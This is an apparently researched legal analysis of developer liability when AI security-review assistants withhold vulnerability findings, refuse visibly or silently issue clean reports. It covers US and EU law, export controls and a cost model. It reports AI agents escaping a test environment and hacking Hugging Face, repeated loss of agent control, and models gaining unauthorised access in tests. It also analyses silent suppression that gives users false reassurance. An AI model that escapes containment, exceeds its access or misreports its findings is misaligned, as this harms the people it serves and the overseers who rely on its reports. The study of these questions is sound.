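A suit filed against OpenAI in California raises the same question about physical harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor blames inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT for delaying his care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. The allegations are unproven, and he would have to show that without that advice he would have seen a doctor in time.

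### Flaws that weaker models can also find

Anthropic has published unusually direct evidence of what a user could have learned from other models. After the Amazon researchers' report prompted export controls in June 2026, Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do so too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and then trained a classifier to block that work.

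Anthropic used these results to show that the bypass was not dangerous. A user harmed by such a block could cite them to show that withholding the finding protected very few people. The developer would reply that a user who could have gotten the same finding from another model is solely to blame for not asking one.

That reply works well after a visible refusal but not after silent suppression, because the clean report is why the clinic didn't ask elsewhere. After silent suppression, the availability of other models helps the clinic show that a simple notice would have led it to the flaw. The clinic might not have needed a $2,000 tester, since a second model could have found the flaw for a few dollars.

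The high-uplift flaws that Anthropic aims to keep Fable 5 from finding are at the other extreme. If only the restricted model can find a flaw, the clinic could argue that the developer withheld something the clinic could not have got elsewhere. But a notice would have done the clinic little good, because another reviewer would probably have missed the flaw too.

| Who can find the flaw? | "The assistant should have reported it" | "The developer should have disclosed the filter" | The developer's reason for withholding |
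|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | Weaker on causation, because the clinic could have looked elsewhere | Stronger, because a warned clinic could have found the flaw cheaply | Weak |
| Only the restricted model | Stronger on causation | Weaker, because a second review would probably have failed | Strong |

Neither a common flaw nor a rare one therefore gives the clinic an ideal case. If the assistant silently suppressed the finding, the clinic's case is strongest when the flaw is common, because the developer had little reason to withhold the finding and a notice would have worked. When the flaw is rare, the circumstances that give the clinic its best evidence of causation also give the developer its best excuse for withholding the finding.

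The breach is evidence of how hard the flaw was to find. If only Fable 5 could find it, the clinic has to explain how the attacker did. The attacker may have been a top expert or have bypassed the filter, but an ordinary criminal's success would suggest that the flaw was not so hard to find.

The time between the review and the breach also matters, because other models keep improving. If the breach happened two years after the review, the developer could argue that the clinic should have checked its software again. A court should compare the tools available when the clinic asked for the review, then consider whether a careful clinic would have asked for another before the attack.

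### The economic loss rule

Even a clinic that proves all of this may lose its negligence claim if its only loss is financial. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019) concerned a storage facility near Los Angeles that leaked about 100,000 tons of natural gas over four months. Some 15,000 people moved out temporarily, and local shops, restaurants and a martial arts school lost much of their business. None of the businesses suing claimed injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to protect them from lost income, even though it plainly had a duty to avoid injuring people nearby.

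Most costs of a breach are in the same category. The clinic pays investigators, lawyers and a notification service, and it loses patients, but none of these losses arises from an injury or a damaged object. Copying a file does not damage it. American courts disagree about whether deleted or scrambled data counts as damaged property, so a clinic whose records were destroyed has a slightly better argument than one whose records leaked. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), a federal appeals court refused to let banks recover from a supermarket chain the cost of replacing payment cards compromised in the chain's data breach.

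California's main exception is for a special relationship, a term that has a narrower meaning here than in the cases about a duty to protect. The plaintiff must be someone a particular transaction was intended to benefit. Cuéllar gives the example of a notary who prepared a will badly, so the intended heir lost her inheritance. In another case, a contractor finished work on a building late, and the restaurant renting the space could sue even though the landlord had hired the contractor.

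Under *Sheen*, a clinic that subscribed directly can't use that route. The court held that the test applies only when the parties have no contract with each other. Where they have one, negligence law doesn't cover financial loss arising from it, because otherwise customers could use tort to escape the terms they had accepted. A clinic that got the assistant through another software company has no contract with the developer, so it could try the special relationship argument that a direct customer can't. It would still have to show that the developer supplied the model for the clinic's benefit in particular, even though the developer may never have heard of it.

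*Sheen* also describes exceptions for parties with a contract. Customers can sue some professionals, such as lawyers, for malpractice, but courts have mostly refused to treat computing as a profession. Customers can also sue an insurer that refuses in bad faith to pay a claim. The California Supreme Court explained that people buy insurance for peace of mind and cannot find another insurer once the loss has happened. Both reasons apply partly to a security review. But the developer, unlike an insurer, does not promise to pay for the loss, and the court has refused to extend the insurance exception to employment contracts and construction bonds.

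Tort claims can also proceed if the duty is independent of the contract. The employees' claim in *Dittman* survived in Pennsylvania for this reason, although they had lost only money. In California, the clinic's best way to avoid the rule is to claim fraud by concealment, if it can meet the two conditions in *Rattagan*.

### When a patient is hurt

Suppose the flaw is in a hospital's computer system instead of the clinic's. An attacker shuts the system down, doctors cannot see a patient's test results, and the patient suffers a stroke that prompt treatment would have prevented. The economic loss rule does not apply, because the injury is physical. California courts presume a duty of care when someone's conduct injures another person, but the patient would still have to show that the developer contributed to the danger or undertook to protect against it.

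Causation is often the harder part of such a case. In September 2020 ransomware disrupted the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance took a critically ill woman to a hospital farther away, where she died. German prosecutors considered charges of negligent homicide against the attackers but could not show that the delay had caused her death. In June 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a patient had died during a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests. The trust listed the long wait for a test result as one of several contributing factors.

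A patient suing an AI developer would have to prove an even longer chain of causation, in which the deleted finding led the hospital to miss a repair, the missed repair allowed the attack, the attack delayed the patient's care, and the delay caused the injury. If a court accepted every step, it could award damages for the injury, and the hospital's contract with the developer would not limit them.

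### Section 230

Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law written for websites. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a social media post usually has to sue the author and not the platform.

An AI system's report is hard to call someone else's information. The clinic supplied the code, but the words "no serious problems found" came from the developer's system. Chris Cox, who helped write Section 230 as a congressman, has said that it won't protect content that ChatGPT creates, as Reason reported. Character.AI defended itself against claims over its chatbots without raising Section 230, according to Fortune (2025).

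Whether Section 230 covers generative AI is still unsettled. Federal judges in northern California have protected a platform that used generative AI to moderate posts, but have doubted whether the protection covers AI tools that rewrite advertisements, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the dismissal stage. In July 2026, Google failed to end a lawsuit over false statements its AI made about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

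A developer has a better argument when its system stays silent. Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent or "otherwise objectionable". In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit suggested that this protection could cover even a service that had helped create the material. A developer could argue that it restricted access to a vulnerability report because the report might help a criminal.

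The Daily Journal published an argument against this reading: the provision is premised on a service moderating other people's content, so it shouldn't cover a system's own output. The Ninth Circuit also held that "otherwise objectionable" has limits in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), where a security company allegedly blocked a rival's programs to hurt the rival's business. Even if the provision covers the deletion, it does not obviously cover the false reassurance that replaced it. The provision would help most in cases of visible refusal, where the clinic's claim is already weak.

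A recent ruling means that a developer who raises Section 230 may have to defend a case for years. Meta and TikTok face thousands of lawsuits over the allegedly addictive design of their apps. Meta (2025) argued on appeal that Section 230 made it immune from claims that it had failed to warn users about features the law protected. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so the court could not yet hear the appeals. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* notes that the judges did not rule on the argument about warnings. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the companies must wait for the cases to finish in the trial court before they can appeal. A developer that lost an early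 Section 230 argument against the clinic in that circuit would likewise have to choose between a long case and a settlement.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, including through court-ordered damages. A developer could argue that liability for withholding a finding would force it to publish information it considers dangerous. It could also argue that choosing what to filter is an editorial decision. The Supreme Court took that view of some social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), though Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether it still applies when an AI system, rather than a person, makes the choice.

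A First Amendment defence is most plausible against a claim that the developer should have described the flaw. Even there, it would also protect doctors who fail to tell patients about a tumour, and courts have long held those doctors liable. The defence is weaker against a claim that the developer should have told customers that its security product withholds some results. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial statements in advertising to keep customers from being misled. The court has since struck down some compelled notices, but it has said that it does not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, and a notice about withheld results is close to an ordinary product warning. The defence fails against a fraud claim because the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

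Judges have also not settled whether an AI system's output is speech. In the *Garcia* case against Character.AI, Judge Conway said she was not prepared to treat it as speech at that early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* observes that plaintiffs who sue over a product's design can avoid both the First Amendment and Section 230. This gives the clinic another reason to challenge the filter rather than the report's wording.

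The two defences are also hard to combine, because the more a developer insists that the output is its own protected speech, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided the information. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), when it held that Section 230 did not protect the app's recommendations to a child because they were TikTok's own expression. English law has no Section 230 and no equally strong rule against compelled speech, so neither defence would help a developer much in an English court.

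### The clinic's case under each design

The table assumes that the clinic subscribed directly under California law, that an attacker caused the $600,000 loss, and that the court has found a duty of care wherever one is arguable.

| Link in the case | Full answer | Visible refusal | Silent suppression | Capability removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system found the flaw | Yes, and reported it | Often unknown, because the block may come first | Provable if logs survive or a new run confirms it | No |
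| The clinic would have acted | It had the chance | It had notice and could have looked elsewhere | Likely, if it can show past repairs or a planned test | Only if a notice would have led it to a better reviewer |
| The hacker's crime breaks the chain | Does not arise | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| The clinic is worse off than without the assistant | No | No | Yes, if it gave up a review that would probably have found the flaw | Same as silent suppression |
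| Other models could find the flaw | Irrelevant | Hurts the clinic | Helps a claim over the missing notice | Helps a claim over the missing notice |
| The economic loss rule | Does not arise | Bars negligence | Bars negligence, but perhaps not fraud | Bars negligence, and fraud is hard to show |
| Section 230 and the First Amendment | Do not arise | Some protection for the refusal | Weak protection for a false report | Weak protection for misleading advertising |
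| Likely result | No claim | The clinic loses | A possible fraud claim, with difficult proof | The clinic probably loses unless the developer promised more |

If a weaker model takes over after a visible refusal and returns a clean report, the clinic's chances depend mainly on the wording of the notice. "Another model is answering" might not make a dentist doubt the result, while "This review may miss flaws that the first model could find" almost certainly should. A patient injured by the same flaw would have to prove most of the same links, but the economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle.

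## Rules that require disclosure and rules that punish it

A developer could avoid most of the clinic's claims by letting its system report every flaw it finds. European law now requires some companies to report certain vulnerabilities. But a developer whose model gives findings to the wrong people risks government action and lawsuits from the victims of attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic lost the use of its two newest models for more than two weeks after a report that one of them had identified vulnerabilities.

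### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually follow a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and they publish the details once users have had time to install it. Some makers ignore reports unless they face a deadline, so researchers often set one. Google's Project Zero team generally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. American law does not generally require anyone to follow this practice or to report a flaw.

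Under this practice, whoever can repair a flaw should hear of it first. If a programmer wrote the booking system for the clinic alone, the clinic should hear first. If the clinic licenses the system from a vendor that supplies a hundred other clinics, the vendor should hear first, because the clinic probably can't repair the flaw and the other clinics are also exposed.

A developer could therefore withhold the details from the user and send them to the vendor. A thief who pasted in stolen code would learn nothing, and the vendor could still fix the flaw. But the developer would need the customer's permission to share what it learned from the customer's files, perhaps through its terms of service. The clinic would also need to know that its review was incomplete, since the vendor might take months to release a fix.

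### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes parts of this practice mandatory for companies that sell software and connected devices. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a repair or other remedy becomes available. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers report once, through a single platform, to a national computer security team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

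The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team may tell them instead. This duty is the closest thing in current European law to a user's right to be told about a flaw. But it applies only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so it doesn't cover a vulnerability that an AI system finds before any attack.

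The duty depends on what the manufacturer knows. It covers products sold before the Act took effect, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers do not have to search old products for problems. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to an unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). If a filter deletes a finding before anyone assesses it, the manufacturer would probably not count as aware of it.

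Article 13(6) covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, share any fix it has written, and address the flaw in its own product. This duty applies from December 11, 2027. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's final guidance says that a manufacturer need not report a flaw the maintainer already knows about, or one in a component that no longer has a maintainer. The manufacturer should also use the maintainer's own reporting channels where they exist, because announcing an unfixed flaw too early could help attackers.

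A company that breaks either rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under the Act, a manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product with digital elements, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The vendor of an installed booking system is a manufacturer, but the clinic isn't, because it only uses the system.

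Whether an AI developer is a manufacturer depends partly on how customers access its model. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the Commission's guidance that "software that executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" is not a covered product for that reason alone, so an assistant that the clinic opens in a web browser normally falls outside the Act. A coding tool or browser extension that the clinic installs is a product, and the cloud model behind it probably counts as part of that product if the same developer built both and the tool can't work without the model.

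If another software company makes the installed tool, that company is the manufacturer. A cloud model that the company neither designed nor took responsibility for is generally not part of its product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the Act overlaps with the EU's AI Act, which may clarify some of these boundaries.

Even a developer that counts as a manufacturer has duties only for its own product, and the clinic's code is not a component of the coding tool that reviews it. The filter that deletes findings is not a reportable vulnerability either, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and an attacker doesn't break in through the filter.

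The developer might have to report a flaw in one situation, when the model finds it in an open-source library that the clinic's system uses and the developer's own installed tool also contains. From December 2027, the developer would have to tell the library's maintainer once it had identified the flaw. Regulators have not settled whether a company has identified a flaw if its model finds it during a customer's review and no employee reads the result.

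| Who learns of the flaw | What the Act requires | From |
|---|---|---|
| The booking system's vendor, after criminals have exploited a flaw in its product | Report to the authorities and inform affected users | September 11, 2026 |
| The vendor, about a flaw in a library its product contains | Tell the library's maintainer and deal with the flaw | December 11, 2027 |
| An AI developer, about a flaw in a library its own installed tool contains | The same | December 11, 2027 |
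| An AI developer, about a flaw only in the clinic's code | Nothing, though anyone may report a flaw in a covered product voluntarily | Does not apply |

The vendor may suffer most from a filtered review. The Act will require it to test its products regularly, and an assistant that silently suppresses findings could mislead the vendor into thinking it had tested them properly. The vendor would then have much the same grounds as the clinic for suing the developer.

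The Act does not require anyone to supply information whose disclosure would harm an EU member state's essential national security interests. An American developer therefore could not rely on this exception merely because an American agency had asked for secrecy.

### State AI laws and the EU AI Act

The main laws on advanced AI models also give the clinic no right to be told about a finding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines catastrophic risk to cover incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach at one dental clinic is far below that threshold, and only the state attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties.

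SB 53 requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a report that includes any generally applicable restrictions on the model's uses. The clinic could argue that a hidden filter that withholds some security findings is such a restriction. The developer would answer that the phrase refers to its rules for customers, such as a ban on writing malware, and that the law lets it omit details to protect cybersecurity. Even if the clinic were right, the law would entitle it only to a general statement about the model, not to a description of the flaw in the clinic's code.

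New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state and leaves enforcement to the authorities.

The EU AI Act helps the clinic's software supplier more than the clinic. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A developer that left a hidden security filter out of that documentation would struggle to argue that it had complied, and the supplier could complain to the European Commission's AI Office. The clinic has no matching right. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but these reports go to the authorities and cover harm that has happened, not flaws that a model has found.

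These laws could still help a claimant indirectly. If a developer published a false account of its restrictions, the clinic could use the publication as evidence of deception, even though it could not sue under SB 53.

### The June 2026 export controls

The US government's action against Anthropic shows the opposite risk. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, this included people inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

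The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic understood that the concern arose from the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. The company complied, but objected that other public models could produce the same minor findings and that the same standard would stop nearly all new model releases.

The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

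Anthropic had trained its stricter classifier before the controls ended. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Users still receive a notice when the classifier blocks a request, so the change led to more refusals, all of them disclosed to users.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can suffer serious consequences over findings that are not dangerous, though it is poor evidence that Fable 5's findings were dangerous. A developer could cite it in court to explain why it kept a wide safety margin. The clinic could accept all of that and still ask why the margin had to be hidden from users, when the government lifted its controls on a product that notifies users of each block.

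A customer might also have sued over the shutdown itself. American contract law generally excuses a company from doing what a government order forbids, as long as the company didn't cause the problem and hadn't accepted the risk. But the directive forbade access only by foreign nationals, so an American clinic could argue that it didn't prevent Anthropic from serving them. Anthropic would answer that it could not obey the order on the day it arrived without suspending everyone. A court would probably accept that answer for a two-week suspension, but it might be less willing to accept it for a year-long one.

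### The vulnerability clearinghouse and the dispute over cryptography

A developer that doesn't want to tell a user about a flaw may be able to tell the government instead. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a clearinghouse through which federal agencies share information about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has committed to take part. Executive orders direct federal agencies and normally create no rights that a private party can enforce, so the clinic could not use this one to demand a finding.

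Reporting to the government could even weaken a developer's defence. One of its better arguments is that nobody at the company knew about the clinic's flaw, and it loses that argument if an employee has read the finding and sent it to an agency. The clinic will also ask why the developer told the government and not the clinic. The agency might not warn the clinic either. Since at least 2010, the US government has had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the vulnerabilities it learns of or keep them secret for intelligence work.

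Federal law offers some protection for such reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over sharing information about vulnerabilities in the ways it prescribes, and creates no duty to share or to warn. It first expired in September 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods, so a developer would have to check that the law was in force on the day it sent the report. The protection covers sharing the information, but not making a false statement to the person whose software has the flaw.

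A similar conflict arose in December 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and messages secret. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

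The companies responded on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

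Suppose one of these weaknesses affects the software that encrypts the clinic's patient records, and the clinic asks an assistant whether its encryption is sound. The developer can reasonably keep the assistant from describing the weakness, and "I can't assess this" would be a visible refusal. Answering "Yes, your encryption is secure" would be worse for the developer than the report on the booking system. The developer's researchers know about the weakness, so the developer would resemble the company in *Klein* that sold seed it knew to be mixed. If the threat isn't immediate, though, the clinic may have suffered no loss.

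### Liability for helping an attacker

If the assistant gives full answers, a thief could paste in the clinic's stolen code, learn about the flaw and copy the patient records. The clinic could then sue the developer for helping the thief.

Duty is easier to establish in this claim than in a claim about silence, because the developer did something that increased the danger. The clinic would not need to show a special relationship or an undertaking. It also would not be bound by the terms of service the thief accepted, because it was not a party to them. But it would have lost only money, so the economic loss rule could defeat a negligence claim, and it would have to show that the thief could not easily have found the flaw some other way.

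Anti-hacking statutes apply mostly to people who act knowingly. California's Penal Code section 502 covers anyone who knowingly and without permission helps to provide a means of breaking into a computer, and it lets the computer's owner sue. A developer that believes it is answering the owner does not have that knowledge. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows some private lawsuits but expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. In England, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a tool, including a program or data, believing that it is likely to be used for hacking.

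The law treats a developer that knows in general that some of its users are criminals differently from one that knows about a particular crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued social media companies for letting the Islamic State use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because offering a service to everyone, while knowing that some users are terrorists, was not the conscious and culpable participation that aiding and abetting requires. The case for liability would be stronger if the developer had kept answering the thief after its own monitoring flagged the account.

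The best-known hacking suits against an AI company concern attacks that its own systems carried out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little human direction, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on September 29 (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group relies on section 502, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

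California's attorney general filed a second suit on November 16. The state alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on liability by early December.

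A win for either plaintiff would not establish that a developer is liable for answering a human attacker's question, because in these cases nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Two of the legal theories could still apply to a developer that withholds findings.

The nonprofit relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, to stop OpenAI from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The same section would stop a developer sued by the clinic from arguing that the model left out the flaw on its own. It still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability.

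In a deception claim, the attorney general can seek fines of $2,500 for each violation, whereas a private customer suing under the same law can recover only the subscription fee. If a developer sent misleading clean reports to 1,000 clinics, and a court counted each report as a violation, the maximum fine would be $2.5 million. The state would not have to prove that anyone had suffered a breach.

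Federal law is just as unsettled. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and asks whether a company can be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

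Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. If it did, a developer that released a dangerous finding would face a clear statutory penalty, while one that withheld a finding would still face only the uncertain claims the clinic could bring.

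### The government contractor defence

A developer that kept a flaw secret because the government wanted it to might argue that the clinic should blame the government. The clinic would get little from suing the United States, because federal law bars negligence claims over the government's policy choices. Companies that follow the government's instructions can sometimes share that protection.

The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications,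 the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not. The court sent the case back to the appeals court to apply that test.

The defence exists to keep juries from second-guessing the government's design choices, so it does not cover choices the government left to the contractor. In the court's example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much cooling it needs. A state can still require the maker to include a safety feature, because the maker can meet both requirements.

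An ordinary AI subscription is very different from the contract in *Boyle*, because the customer is the clinic rather than the government and a general-purpose assistant is not military equipment. Some federal courts have extended the *Boyle* defence to civilian goods, but the Ninth Circuit has confined it to military equipment.

A developer would also have trouble with the first condition. Anthropic worked closely with the government while building its stricter classifier, and a government body tested it, but testing a finished safeguard isn't specifying one. The developer would need documents showing that officials had considered and approved the feature the clinic complains about. If officials had asked only for a filter that blocks certain findings, they would have left open whether to notify users, as with the safety feature in the air conditioner. In a 1990 asbestos case, a federal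 appeals court in New York applied the same reasoning to warnings, holding that a contractor must show that the government itself dictated their content, not merely that it approved the product.

### Orders and requests

A binding order protects a company much better than a request does, because an order can make it impossible for the company to obey both federal and state law. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court barred patients from suing the makers of generic drugs for inadequate warnings, since federal rules did not let those makers change their labels on their own. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection to sue the maker of a brand-name drug. Federal regulators had approved the drug's label, but the company had been free to strengthen the warning.

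The same question would decide much of the clinic's case. An order that forbids a developer to describe a weakness would defeat a claim that the developer should have done so. But it would not defeat a claim that the developer should have told the clinic its review was incomplete, unless the order also forbids any notice.

A company is free to refuse a government request. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, AT&T allegedly gave the NSA access to its customers' communications without warrants. In *Hepting v. AT&T* (2006), a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the customers' lawsuit, despite the government's argument that the case would expose state secrets. Dozens of similar suits followed. Congress ended them in 2008 with a statute that protected telephone companies if the government had assured them in writing that the programme was lawful. The companies would probably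 not have needed the statute if the government's request had been a complete defence.

The reported NSA request of December 2026 would therefore not protect either lab from its users' claims. It would be useful defense evidence in a negligence case, because an expert agency's concern supports the view that releasing a finding would endanger other people. It would help less against a fraud claim, because a company that misleads its customers at an agency's request has still misled them.

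| What the government did | Example | Likely effect on a user's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Made a request | The reported NSA request | Evidence that withholding was reasonable, but not a defence in itself |
| Approved precise specifications in a procurement contract | The helicopter in *Boyle* | Bars claims about the features it specified |
| Issued a binding order | The export controls of June 2026 | Excuses what the order required, and no more |
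| Passed an immunity statute | The 2008 law on telephone companies | Bars the claims that the statute covers |

Congress has passed one immunity law that could apply to future orders. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct companies' production for national defence and protects them from damages for acts that result from obeying. A developer could rely on it only if the government issued the order under that Act.

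The government could also stop a case, without giving the developer a defence, by asking the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The log of a suppressed finding might be such evidence. If the case cannot continue without it, the judge may dismiss the claim, however strong it is.

English courts have no equivalent of *Boyle* and would ask whether a statute required or authorised what the company did. British ministers can issue secret orders under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that require technology companies to keep the ability to hand over data. In February 2025, after press reports that Apple had received such an order, the company withdrew its strongest form of cloud encryption from British users. It could not lawfully confirm that the order existed, but it told customers that the feature was no longer available. A developer under a similar order could likewise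 tell the clinic, without explaining why, that its review was incomplete.

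## How liability changes what labs restrict

An AI lab that doesn't want its model to reveal vulnerabilities to attackers can answer everyone anyway, refuse openly, withhold the finding without telling the user, train the capability away, or give access to vetted users and refuse everyone else. Each choice harms somebody, and courts would make the lab pay for only part of that harm. A lab that compares only its legal costs may therefore not choose the least harmful policy.

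### The lab's costs in an invented case

Suppose a lab's filter flags 100,000 requests a year, 99,000 from defenders (people protecting software they are responsible for) and 1,000 from attackers. If the lab withholds the findings, 0.1% of the defenders each lose $600,000 in a breach that the finding would have prevented, for a total of $59.4 million. If the lab answers, 1% of the attackers each cause $10 million of harm that they couldn't have caused otherwise, for a total of $100 million.

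Suppose courts make the lab pay 1% of defenders' losses if it visibly refuses to answer, 20% if it silently suppresses a finding and 2% if it has removed the capability. Suppose they also make it pay 10% of the harm attackers cause with the help of its answers. These percentages are guesses that allow for victims who never sue, claims that fail and contracts that cap damages.

For trusted access, suppose vetted users send half of the defenders' requests and 5% of the attackers get through the vetting. Everyone else gets a visible refusal.

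| Choice | Defenders' losses | Harm by attackers | Lab's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | $0 | $100m | $10m |
| Visible refusal | $59.4m | $0 | $0.6m |
| Silent suppression | $59.4m | $0 | $11.9m |
| Capability removal | $59.4m | $0 | $1.2m |
| Trusted access | $29.7m | $5m | $0.8m |

Withholding causes about $40 million less harm than answering everyone, and a visible refusal is the cheapest way for the lab to withhold. The table probably overstates the cost of visible refusal, because some defenders who see a refusal will find the flaw another way. If half of them do, their losses fall to $29.7 million and the lab's liability falls to $0.3 million.

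Trusted access causes the least harm in the table, $34.7 million, but it costs the lab about $0.2 million more than refusing everyone, even before vetting costs. Courts in this example hold the lab liable for ten times as large a share of the harm when it answers an attacker as when it refuses a defender. Trusted access costs the lab less than refusing everyone only if fewer than 30 of the 1,000 attackers get through.

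### When the ranking changes

| Change to the assumptions | Full answer | Visible refusal | Silent suppression | Cheapest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $0.6m | $11.9m | Visible refusal |
| Courts charge nothing for attackers' harm | $0 | $0.6m | $11.9m | Full answer |
| Courts charge 20% after a visible refusal too | $10m | $11.9m | $11.9m | Full answer |
| Victims discover half of the suppression | $10m | $0.6m | $5.9m | Visible refusal |
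| Victims discover 4% of the suppression | $10m | $0.6m | $0.5m | Silent suppression |
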